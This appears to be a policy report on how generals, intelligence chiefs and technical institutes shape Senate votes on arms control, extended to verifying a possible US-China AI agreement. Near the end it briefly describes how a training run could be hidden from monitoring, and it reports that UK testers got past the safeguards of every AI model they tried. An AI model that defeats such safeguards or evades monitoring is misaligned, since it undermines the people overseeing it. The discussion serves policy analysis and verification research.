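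He found no sign that surprising advice was more persuasive. Americans tend to think that officers dislike humanitarian missions, so an officer who supports one should be more convincing, for the same reason that an Air Force general is persuasive when he gives up his own missiles. Yet military support had much the same effect in both stories. But only about 200 people read each supportive version, so the test could have missed a real advantage of several points. Respondents may also not have known or remembered what officers were supposed to prefer.

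An experiment on the 2012 presidential election gives slightly more support to the idea that surprising endorsements are more persuasive. Dropp and Feaver reported that endorsements from veterans and members of the military helped President Obama more than his Republican opponent. If voters expected military people to favour the Republican, an endorsement of Obama was more informative. The effect was not large. In *Military Campaigns*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2012) concluded that such endorsements matter only in a close race and may damage the military's nonpartisan reputation.

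Robinson measured that damage in a November 2017 survey of 1,038 people recruited through Qualtrics. Each read a profile of a retired senior commander. His combat tours, commands and degrees were always the same, but his life after the military varied. In one version, he did historical research and endorsed nobody. In the other two, he appeared on cable news, advised a presidential campaign and took sides on policy, for either the left or the right. Respondents rated his expertise and trustworthiness. The table shows the difference in his combined score between each partisan version and the nonpartisan one.

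| Respondents | Left-wing activist | Right-wing activist |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | +6.8% | −17.0% |
| Independents | −1.0% | −9.0% |
| Republicans | −19.9% | Slight rise, within chance |

Respondents objected to partisanship only when it came from the other side. They even thought that an officer from the other side knew less about his profession, although his record was the same. After reading about one such officer, Democrats and Republicans also rated the whole military about 5% less credible.

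A retired general who campaigns against a president's treaty therefore loses little credibility with the senators and voters who already agree with him, but he may lose a lot with those he needs to persuade. This could help explain why the rival lists of former officials seem to have changed so few minds in 1999.

### When the subject is a treaty

The experiment closest to an arms control vote tested government criticism rather than military endorsement. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) surveyed 1,219 Americans about the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the US government had tried to discredit. Some respondents read official criticism of the treaty, and others read about the views of social groups. Both could turn people against the treaty, but official arguments about security and the treaty's institutional flaws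 were most effective. Respondents who disliked nuclear weapons still disliked them afterward. If this carries over to other treaties, a military chief could convince voters that a particular agreement was unsafe without weakening their general wish for fewer weapons.

Alexandra Guisinger and Elizabeth Saunders, who also worked on the formal model of ratification, ran nine experiments comparing messages from experts with messages from party leaders. According to Robinson's summary, specialists can have some influence, but it depends on how far the parties have already divided over the issue. Where the parties have divided, people listen to their own party.

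By this standard, experts should be fairly good at persuading the public on arms control. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*, surveyed 1,000 American adults in the autumn of 2023. Between 84% and 88% of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed that the United States should negotiate a replacement for New START with Russia. Only 15% of respondents said they knew what the existing treaty dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. After the interviewers explained its aims, 94% called it important. Opinions formed that quickly can probably change quickly too, and Smetana and colleagues expect that experts and politicians could change them. The most common reason for opposing talks with Russia or China was fear of cheating, which they think politicians could easily exploit.

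Senators, by contrast, had already divided by party over New START. If experts persuade only where the parties have not yet taken sides, a general might win over most Republican voters and still have little influence on Republican senators.

### From voters to senators

Senators also differ from survey respondents in other ways. A respondent reads one paragraph about an unfamiliar crisis and answers a minute later, while senators have months to think about a treaty. Their staff can look for flaws in a general's testimony, the intelligence agencies can brief them in secret, and they may have known the general for years. They also hear other people, often other generals, contradict him. All this should make a bare endorsement less powerful than it is in a survey, and make senators better at telling a sceptic's praise from a loyal appointee's. Party leaders can also reward or punish senators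 for their votes, which nobody does to survey respondents for their answers.

Even small effects could matter in the Senate, though. If the chiefs had opposed New START and this had cost it the same 7 points among the 97 senators who voted, about seven supporters would have switched, leaving the treaty with 64 votes, one fewer than it needed. A gain of 3 points would not have saved the test ban in 1999, which fell 18 votes short. These sums only illustrate the scale, because an average across thousands of people is a very poor guide to the few senators still undecided near the end.

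An endorsement could also influence senators indirectly, if it persuades voters and senators then follow the voters. Experiments on politicians give this some support. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic responsiveness*, asked members of the British parliament, and American and British government employees who worked on policy, to imagine advising their leader in a crisis. Iran had killed thousands with missiles and chemical weapons, and the leader was considering a nuclear response. Some participants read that 81% of citizens had backed such a response, and others read that public support was low. All the groups were more willing to use nuclear weapons when the public was in favour. In a second crisis, after a North Korean nuclear attack, the polls had a clear effect only on the British government employees. *Atomic responsiveness* also cites an experiment in which members of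 the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters.

Politicians pay attention to polls, at least in hypothetical crises. However, none of these experiments varied what experts said, and the participants in *Atomic responsiveness* were responding to sharply different levels of public support. An endorsement from a general that moves opinion by 3 points gives a senator far less reason to reconsider. Voters must also hear about an endorsement before it can change their opinion. The Pew survey of December 2010 found that few people had heard much about New START, and presumably fewer knew what Admiral Mullen had told the Armed Services Committee.

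The 2012 and 2016 experiments suggest that a senator who still wants protection against a future opponent's advertisements should worry most about a general who opposed the treaty, since opposition is what voters respond to.

### Officers' credibility after the dismissals

Americans trust the military more than they trust politicians. *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey 2025) finds that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq widened this gap. But when Robinson compared several polls from around 2017, the share of Republicans with high confidence in the military was more than 20 points higher than the share of Democrats. The partisan gap was 28 points for the police and 50 for the presidency.

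Those polls predate the dismissals of General Brown and other senior officers since 2025. Senator Reed worried about the lesson other officers would take from the dismissals, and so about how they would behave. No published experiment seems to have tested the separate question of whether the public, or senators, now believe officers less. A researcher could test this fairly easily by telling a random half of respondents that the president had dismissed the previous chairman, then showing all of them the new chairman's endorsement.

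In a third study, from March 2017, Robinson gave people unflattering information about the military. Democrats and independents updated their opinions of it fairly reasonably, while Republicans used the information in a more biased way. If people come to see the remaining officers as the president's allies, Robinson's results on retired activist officers suggest that Democrats will trust them less but Republicans won't. The comparison is loose because the officers in his profiles had campaigned openly for a party, while a serving general may simply have stayed in his job.

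That loss might not take many votes away from a treaty signed by President Trump, because Democratic senators have seldom needed a general to persuade them to support arms control. A Democratic president who inherited the same officers might even benefit, because Republicans would have less reason to suspect the officers of sharing his views. He would gain much less from officers he had promoted after dismissing Trump's.

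Frequent use of endorsements could reduce trust in the military among members of both parties. CNAS quotes a 2013 warning by Golby, Dropp and Feaver that the public might gradually come to see the military as "just another political interest group" if presidents kept seeking its public support. They still recommended more congressional oversight and more public testimony, where officers can give measured and qualified advice. The surveys they drew on did not test such advice. Respondents learned only that military leaders were for or against an operation, whereas the chiefs have often attached conditions to their support.

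## Intelligence agencies and military commands as witnesses on an AI agreement

No AI treaty is before the Senate. In September 2026, after President Xi visited Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither these nor the few remarks by the two presidents need the Senate's consent. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

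Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards would be good. When they asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

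Trump has also avoided binding rules at home. On 29 September the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal and external reviews of their work. Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). Clayton is a lawyer who used to regulate the financial markets. The other members Trump named include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, but no serving military officer, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

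If these contacts led to a treaty with real limits on AI, senators would want somebody they trusted to vouch for four things:

- The danger is real, and serious enough to justify giving something up.
- The United States would see the other side cheating.
- The treaty would not leave the United States weaker than its rivals.
- The technical limits would work, so that a country that obeyed them could not build the dangerous systems anyway.

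Senators voting on nuclear treaties hardly needed a witness to tell them about the danger. Senator Dianne Feinstein began her 2010 speech for New START by showing her colleagues photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. There are no such photographs for AI, so senators would depend more on experts to tell them how dangerous it is. Those experts would mostly be people who evaluate AI models, who would also have to judge the technical limits. Intelligence agencies are the obvious witnesses on cheating, and military commanders on relative strength.

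### McCone and the test ban of 1963

John McCone, the director of the CIA, was sceptical of test bans. In February 1963 he thought that a treaty under discussion would stop American weapons from improving without any guarantee that the Soviet Union would stop too (McCone, *Memorandum for the File*, 1963). On 2 July he warned the secretary of defense that a ban would preserve the Soviet lead in the largest weapons and that some secret tests would be too small to detect (*Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone*, 1963). Yet in August he testified in favour of the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

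The limited treaty left out the tests that were hardest to detect. *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by McCone, July 26* records that senior officials agreed at a meeting that the United States could police a ban on atmospheric tests with its own equipment. A ban on all tests would need detection stations on Soviet soil and some inspections. McCone could be reassuring about cheating because the negotiators had mostly banned tests that his agency and the Air Force could detect from outside Soviet territory.

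McCone wasn't an impartial witness, though. He had supported an atmospheric ban since 1959, and said in July 1963 that he could hardly oppose one now. At the planning meeting on 21 July, Robert McNamara suggested a paper on whether the treaty was in the country's interest. McCone objected that the government had already endorsed the idea and that a new appraisal might leak, and he wanted a paper making the case for the treaty instead. McNamara withdrew his suggestion, according to the State Department's record. McCone also telephoned senators to find out how they would vote and reported their answers to the White House.

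Senators treated McCone's testimony with great respect. In *Director's Testimony on the Test Ban Treaty* (Warner 1963), written three days after the vote, the CIA's legislative counsel counted thirteen senators who had mentioned McCone in the debate. Most had urged their colleagues to read his testimony before deciding. But all thirteen were Democrats, and three of them, Frank Lausche, Richard Russell and John Stennis, voted against the treaty. Warner was writing to McCone, his own director, so he had no reason to play down the compliments. His memorandum is good evidence that senators thought McCone competent, but it does not identify any vote that McCone changed.

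The treaty's supporters did not rely on detection alone. Senator William Fulbright told the Senate that the Soviet Union had its own reasons to comply: its scientists probably thought they had reached rough parity, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened its leaders, and it had accepted a bitter quarrel with China to sign. An intelligence agency can also assess such motives, but with much less certainty than it can detect a nuclear explosion.

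### The listening posts in Iran

SALT II, the missile treaty that President Carter signed in 1979, limited the features of missiles as well as their number. Each side could introduce only one new type of land-based missile. An existing missile generally counted as a new type if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload changed by more than 5%. American satellites could count silos, but measuring a missile's performance required telemetry, the data a missile radios to its own engineers during a test flight. Two American listening posts in northern Iran had recorded telemetry from the main Soviet test range in Kazakhstan. The United States lost both in the Iranian revolution, a few months before Carter signed the treaty.

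Officials then gave senators different dates for replacing the posts. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, said in April that the country could recover what it needed to verify SALT II within about a year. Newspapers reported that Stansfield Turner, the CIA director, had told senators in a closed session that a full replacement would take until 1984. Both may have been right, since Brown was talking about what the treaty required and Turner about everything the posts had collected. But a senator looking for a reason to doubt the treaty could now cite the head of the CIA.

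Senator John Glenn of Ohio took the problem more seriously than most. He was a Democrat, a former test pilot and the first American to orbit the Earth, so other senators could not easily dismiss his technical objections. He said he favoured arms control but would not support a treaty that the United States could not verify. In November 1979 he voted against SALT II in the Foreign Relations Committee, which approved it by only 9 votes to 6.

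Carter could promise Senator Nunn the larger defence budget he demanded, but he could not quickly settle Glenn's doubts, because that required replacing a listening post. Glenn had specified what troubled him, so evidence of a working replacement might have won his vote. He is one of the few senators in the record whose position seems to have depended mainly on an intelligence judgement.

The Senate Intelligence Committee published its own findings that October. It thought the agencies could monitor most limits on the number of weapons with high confidence. Limits on the quality of weapons would be much harder to monitor, and the agencies could monitor a few provisions only with low confidence. Witnesses on an AI agreement would probably have to draw the same distinction, because counting computers is easier than finding out what they are doing.

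### Two readings of the New START estimate

In June 2010 the intelligence agencies finished a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on how well they could monitor New START. Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, and its vice chairman, Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican, both studied the estimate and heard the same officials. According to the Congressional Record, Feinstein told the Senate that the agencies could monitor the treaty effectively, while Bond said he had no doubt that the United States "cannot reliably verify" the treaty's central limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

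They disagreed mainly about what the treaty had to achieve:

| Issue | Feinstein | Bond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The agencies can do their job and will know more with the treaty than without it | The United States can establish whether Russia is within the limit |
| Ten warhead inspections a year | Inspectors choose the base and the missile, then check them against Russian data | They sample only 2% to 3% of the Russian force |
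| Counting the warheads actually on each missile | Ends the guessing about how many a missile carries | Satellites cannot see them |
| A sudden Russian build-up | Unlikely, since Russian forces were shrinking and secret deployments might be discovered | Russia could legally store spare warheads and missiles nearby |
| Consequences of cheating | American forces would still deter Russia | A large breach would be destabilising even if they did |

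The counting rule shows how one fact could support both conclusions. Under the START treaty of 1991, each type of missile counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, so the United States could count missiles by satellite and multiply to get the total. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was more accurate but required inspectors to look inside. Feinstein valued the accuracy and Bond disliked the dependence on Russian cooperation, so even a perfect description of the rule from the agencies could still have left them in disagreement.

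Bond's point about sampling was weaker than it sounds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* accused him of "a mistake in statistics", among other errors. The chance of catching a cheat depends on the number of inspections and how widespread the cheating is, and much less on the share of the force inspected. If one missile in ten carried undeclared warheads, ten random inspections would have a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile, and thirty inspections over three years would have a 96% chance.

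But Bond's better argument was that a missile carrying more warheads than declared would prove that Russia had made a false declaration, not that its total was above 1,550. Russia could also always offer an excuse. Deciding whether it had violated the treaty was part of verification, and an intelligence estimate covers only monitoring.

Senators also argued about whether cheating would matter. The State Department had concluded that even large-scale cheating would leave American submarines and bombers able to retaliate. Supporters meant this to be reassuring, but opponents drew one of their best questions from it. Bond asked what the treaty was worth if no amount of Russian cheating was significant. John McCain put much the same objection to General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command. Chilton then said that cheating would have an effect and that the United States would detect "significant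 cheating", according to The Washington Times (2010).

Secrecy made the disagreement harder to settle. Feinstein and Bond each wrote a classified letter for their colleagues. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) has only a two-sentence chapter on the Intelligence Committee's views, which lists where senators could read the letters. Few senators had time to master the estimate, and those who did could not quote it in public. The others had to choose between Feinstein and Bond, and the easiest way was by party. One senator who opposed the treaty quoted Bond's conclusion and said he shared Bond's concerns (Congressional Record).

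Saxby Chambliss, a Georgia Republican on the Intelligence Committee, read the estimate. He told the Senate on 16 December 2010 that it dealt with the agencies' concerns appropriately, but that he still had questions about the classified material and would review it again over the weekend (Congressional Record, *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation*). He voted no six days later. Verification was only one of his five concerns, so the estimate may not have decided his vote, but it evidently did not reassure him enough.

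The clearest public statement came from James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, who said that "from an intelligence perspective only" the country was better off with the treaty. Senator Jeanne Shaheen went further, claiming that the intelligence community "strongly supports" New START. Inspections and data exchanges would give Clapper's analysts more information, and even Bond agreed with this in general. But an intelligence chief can nearly always say that he would rather have more information, so Clapper's answer did little to help senators judge whether the treaty was worth its limits on American forces.

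### What the agencies could see of an AI programme

The promise Bessent described in Shenzhen, to keep humans involved in military decisions, would be extremely hard to monitor. A satellite photograph of a drone does not show whether its software waits for an operator's approval. Even an inspector who read the software could not be sure that nobody would change it the next day. If a president asked the Senate to approve this promise as a treaty, an honest intelligence director would have to say that his agencies might learn of a violation from a spy or an intercepted message, but could not count on it.

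Limits on computing would be easier to monitor, because developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make and which use a lot of electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways to detect forbidden training or data centres by how much cooperation they require. Satellite images, energy data, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers require little or none. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require the other country's permission. A third group requires changes to the chips so that they report their location or how they are used.

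The table applies this distinction to four things that an agreement might limit.

| Limit | What agencies might learn from outside | What would need access |
|---|---|---|
| Very large data centres | Location, size, power supply and cooling | The number and type of chips inside |
| A country's stock of advanced chips | A rough total from factory output, sales and smuggling cases | Serial numbers checked against a declaration |
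| Large training runs | Hints from power use, informants and intercepted messages | Records of the computation, checked against the chips |
| What an AI system can do, or may do without human approval | Very little unless the country deploys the system or a source reveals it | Tests of the system itself |

The first row is the most promising for a witness. The largest AI data centres take many months to build and draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a small city. They need substations and rows of cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. A country could hide some of this equipment underground or disguise it as industry, but doing so would be expensive.

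How much the agencies could say about training runs would depend on where negotiators set the limit. Suppose a treaty banned runs above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 executive order, since revoked, required American companies to report. Take a chip that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts with its supporting equipment, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100 of 2022. The run would take about 2.9 million chip-days:

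- To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts.
- To finish in a year, it would need about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts.
- If it also split the work between five sites, each would use little more than 2 megawatts, less than many ordinary data centres.

Developers have divided runs between sites, though this slows the work and adds engineering problems. A cheat willing to accept the delay could therefore hide a run that satellites would detect if it were done quickly. Newer chips do more work per watt, so runs become easier to hide every year. An intelligence director might testify with high confidence about detecting runs a hundred times larger than this one, but with low confidence about detecting runs at the limit.

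It is also hard to tell from the power supply what the chips are doing. A company can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. Chips training a single model tend to work and pause together, which can make their power use fluctuate, but an operator could smooth out the fluctuations with batteries. A country could also keep a large stock of chips for permitted work and switch them to forbidden training within days. Bond had worried about spare warheads stored near their missiles for the same reason.

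Late detection would also do more harm under an AI agreement than under an arms control treaty. If inspectors find a missile that breaks a treaty, the owner can take it out of service, but a trained model can be copied and hidden on ordinary storage devices. A year's delay might have been tolerable under New START, because by Feinstein's account Russia's forces had been shrinking for a decade, but it could cause an AI agreement to fail. Senators should therefore ask the agencies whether they would discover a secret training run and how soon.

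### Inspections and their cost

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check training without relying on satellites. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is working on, the developer keeps records of the training run, and inspectors test whether the snapshots from a sample of chips match the records. Inspectors must also track chips from the factory onwards, because a country could otherwise train a forbidden model on chips it never declared.

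This resembles New START's inspections, in which Russia declared what was on each missile and Americans checked a sample. The method would let an intelligence director say much more than a photograph of a building would. But it requires trustworthy chip hardware, and a country that makes its own chips might tamper with them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), suggest combining protections built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and information from people who work with the chips, so that a cheating country would have to defeat several safeguards at once. They acknowledge that many of these technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

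In 1999 the directors of the weapons laboratories had to tell the Senate that their replacement for nuclear tests was unfinished, and opponents cited the timetable for finishing it as an argument against the test ban. A witness on AI monitoring would be in a similar position if the treaty reached the Senate before the monitoring equipment was ready. A treaty that limited only very large data centres at first, and added limits on training runs once the devices worked, would be easier to defend but would control less, as the Limited Test Ban did.

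Inspections would also apply to the United States, and Chinese inspectors at American data centres might learn about company secrets, private customers or military work. The Pentagon has limited monitoring for this reason before. Feinstein said New START provided for data from no more than five missile tests a year partly because a broader exchange might have exposed American missile defence interceptors, and the Defense Department had not agreed to that. She argued that the treaty did not need the data, but McCain thought future Russian missiles would be harder to assess without it. A commander who insisted on keeping inspectors away from his AI systems could likewise protect American secrets but weaken the evidence that China was complying.

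### Clayton as a witness

If an AI agreement reached the Senate soon, Clayton would probably present the agencies' judgement. The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) reports that Trump wanted his task force to keep the United States ahead in AI, and quotes Clayton as saying "the risk of not being first is high". Clayton has also rejected calls to pause AI development, arguing that other countries would carry on.

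Clayton's record would make his support for a limit on AI more convincing than support from an official who had always wanted one. McCone's history as a sceptic gave him the same advantage in 1963. But the president can fire Clayton, who now runs part of the administration's AI policy. If Trump negotiated the agreement, senators would expect his intelligence director to defend it. They would learn more if Clayton expressed doubts, or if career analysts gave the Intelligence Committee an estimate that matched his public testimony.

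He might also have fewer people to do the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* argues that funding cuts at the intelligence director's office, the State Department and the Energy Department's nuclear nonproliferation arm have left the country less able to carry out a successor to New START. An AI agreement would need some of the same skills, as well as analysts who understand chips and data centres.

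### Commands that use AI and defend against it

Several military commands could testify on whether an agreement would leave the United States weaker. Cyber Command attacks foreign networks and defends the Pentagon's. Its commander has normally also led the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, so one officer could testify about both Chinese compliance and the military consequences of cheating. That would be convenient for senators, but they would depend on one person's judgement for two of their four questions. President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh from both posts in April 2025, one of the removals that may make other officers more cautious.

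Strategic Command can speak about AI and nuclear weapons, and Indo-Pacific Command about a possible war with China, in which both sides would use AI to find targets and direct drones. The chiefs would have to combine these views with those of the services, which buy the equipment.

So far commanders have mostly told Congress how they want to use AI. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2025 that it would help his staff handle information faster, while people would keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Congress has encouraged this interest, ordering a five-year plan for using AI in military cyber operations in a defence law of December 2022. No serving commander appears to have given Congress a public judgement on an international limit on AI training, so senators have no earlier testimony to compare with a future endorsement.

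The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, came closer to giving one. Its vice chairman was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In its 2021 final report, the commission opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could verify one and it doubted that Russia and China would comply. But it wanted the United States to seek commitments from both countries that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. China agreed to a version of this in November 2024, when Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

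Officers could easily endorse such a commitment because it matches what the United States already does, so senators would learn very little about its value from the endorsement. The broader promise that Bessent described is less simple. Since the 1980s, American warships have carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person might react too slowly. An officer could tell the Senate whether such firings count as "major military actions", and would certainly want to know before supporting the text.

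A limit on training new models would affect the armed forces even if it exempted military work, because they buy much of their AI from the companies that the treaty would restrict. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Commanders' support for a limit on these companies would be credible but hard to get, because they would be giving up tools they expected to use, as Air Force generals do when they accept a treaty that removes their missiles.

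Cyber Command has reasons both to support and to oppose an AI agreement. A more capable model could help its operators break into foreign networks, but a similar Chinese model would threaten the networks it defends. If its commander thought the United States was well ahead, he would probably resist a limit that let China catch up. If he thought China was about to catch up, or that defence was becoming harder than attack, he might favour one. Senators would need to know which he believed to judge whether his support was surprising.

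The services would also name conditions. They might ask for money for cyber defence and for satellites to watch foreign data centres, or for the right to keep enough chips in reserve to resume training if China broke the agreement. A reserve would protect the United States if the treaty collapsed. But China would presumably demand the same right, and if both countries held large reserves, a sudden violation, the kind the agencies find hardest to predict, would be more likely to succeed.

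Even a commander with no such conflict could answer only part of the question about American strength. The chiefs had authority on missiles because their own forces operated the weapons and had planned for decades how to use them. Private companies develop the leading AI models, and an officer knows about the next one mainly from what its developer tells him. He can judge what a Chinese system would do to American ships or networks, but he has less basis for judging how far ahead American companies are or how much of that lead they would lose under a treaty. Senators who doubted the president's motives would probably press the officer hardest on the American lead, and Republicans and Democrats already differ in how much they trust officers.

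## Technical institutes, national laboratories and company scientists as witnesses on an AI agreement

An officer who learns about the next AI model from its developer cannot tell senators how dangerous it will be, or whether a limit on training would contain the danger. On both points senators would need technical witnesses, as they needed the laboratory directors to tell them about warheads. The nuclear record suggests five tests of how much such a witness's word is worth:

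- Direct responsibility: the witness answers for the technology and will take the blame if he is wrong. The laboratory directors must report on the condition of the warheads every year.
- Access: he knows the secret or proprietary facts. Hecker and Tarter could describe faults in particular warheads that most outside critics had no way to study.
- Independence from the president: Senator Sessions discounted the directors' support for stockpile stewardship in 1999 because they worked for Clinton.
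- No gain from the answer: the directors' budgets depended partly on what they told Congress.
- A reputation for scepticism about limits: Schlesinger's support for New START was informative because he had fought the test ban.

No witness in the treaty debates clearly passed all five tests, and the tests conflict. The people who run a technology have access and responsibility, but they usually gain or lose from what they say about it. Outsiders have less at stake but need the insiders' permission to see anything.

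### JASON and the National Academies

JASON is a group of scientists and engineers, most of them at universities, who study technical questions for government agencies. In 1995 it examined whether American warheads were reliable and whether further tests of various sizes would increase confidence in them. It concluded that the country could maintain its arsenal without underground tests, even under a permanent test ban. According to the Arms Control Association, JASON's report informed President Clinton's decision to seek a ban on tests of every size.

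JASON returned to the subject in 2009, after a House subcommittee asked for a review of the programme that renews ageing warheads. The group found that the methods already in use could keep the warheads in service for decades with no expected loss of confidence in them. Although the laboratories had given JASON's members regular access and three serving weapons scientists had advised them, the laboratory directors disputed parts of the study in letters to Congress. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos wanted to increase the warheads' performance margins in advance, and George Miller of Livermore worried about the risk from many small changes over time.

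JASON's chairman, the physicist Roy Schwitters, replied in his testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 15 July 2010. The margin, M, is the amount by which a warhead's performance exceeds the minimum it needs, and U is the uncertainty in that estimate. Schwitters argued that M means little by itself and that scientists should look at the ratio M/U. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proven component has a margin of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, for a ratio of 2.5. A redesign raises the margin to 15, but scientists understand the new part less well, so the uncertainty rises to 8. The ratio falls to about 1.9, and scientists can vouch for the warhead less confidently despite its larger margin. On Miller's point, Schwitters said that the panel had looked for evidence of accumulating risk and found none.

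Carl Levin, the committee's Democratic chairman, thanked JASON for being "really independent and distinguished". Its members could return to their university careers whatever they concluded, and they had seen enough classified data to argue with the directors about details. But they did not have to certify the warheads, so a senator who feared a failure could reasonably give more weight to the directors' caution. JASON also relies on agencies to commission its work. The Pentagon ended its contract with the group in 2019, and the National Nuclear Security Administration had to take over as its sponsor.

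The National Academies, which advise the government on science, twice reviewed the technical case for the test ban after its defeat. General Shalikashvili requested the first study while he was working on the treaty for Clinton. The committee, which included a former director of Los Alamos, concluded in 2002 that the United States could maintain confidence in its warheads under the treaty if it paid for the necessary work. A second committee reported in 2012 that the country was better able than ever to maintain the warheads and detect secret tests. Senators could hardly dismiss two of its members as enthusiasts for arms control. Bruce Tarter had given senators guarded answers in 1999, and Admiral Richard Mies had opposed deeper cuts in 2000.

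Both reports answered the technical doubts that senators had cited in 1999, but they came years after that vote, and no new vote followed either one. President George W. Bush opposed the treaty, and President Obama, who favoured it, never brought it back to the Senate floor. The absence of a new vote is therefore weak evidence about how persuasive the reports were.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

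The government's main public tester of AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Its mandate, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is supposed to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The mandate does not mention loss of human control over AI, which may be the danger a treaty is meant to prevent.

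The centre must also promote American AI. Its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and slides NIST (2026) presented in March list the adoption of American AI at home and abroad among its aims. Its endorsement of an international limit would therefore be surprising, and that would make it informative if senators believed its staff had reached the conclusion freely.

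They would have reason to doubt it. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A month later, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quoted critics who feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings. Others hoped that being nearer the president would bring money and attention to the centre, which has a budget of $10 million a year.

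The centre's staff have little legal protection. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set the centre's present direction in June 2025, and he or a successor could change it. A clause in the law protects laboratory directors who give Congress their professional views on the nuclear stockpile, but it does not cover views on AI.

The centre can speak most freely about Chinese models. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the centre later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so the centre did not need the developers' permission to test them. It does need a company's agreement to test an unreleased American model. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to such tests, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI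 Developers* (2026). But in August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. For now the centre would probably be a better witness on how far China lags behind than on how dangerous the leading American models are.

### The weapons laboratories and Britain's institute

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have classified knowledge of weapons and directors whom senators already know, and CAISI has neither. Testing whether an AI model could help somebody build a nuclear bomb requires that classified knowledge, because the tester must know which of the model's answers are correct. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in August 2025 that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories on a filter that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear science from harmless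 ones. The filter was right about 96% of the time in early tests. A laboratory director could testify about that kind of danger with nearly as much authority as about warheads.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argues in the committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* that the federal government, with the national laboratories and its experts on cyber and biological threats, must lead the testing of the most advanced models. But the laboratories do not design or keep these models. Their directors would have no special standing on whether a system might escape human control, and testing AI would give them another programme that needs funding. The laboratories also use the technology. Los Alamos agreed in January 2025 to run OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers.

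Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that it had tested more than 30 advanced models and that its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they tried. That finding bears directly on whether technical limits would work, and no American president can fire the institute's testers.

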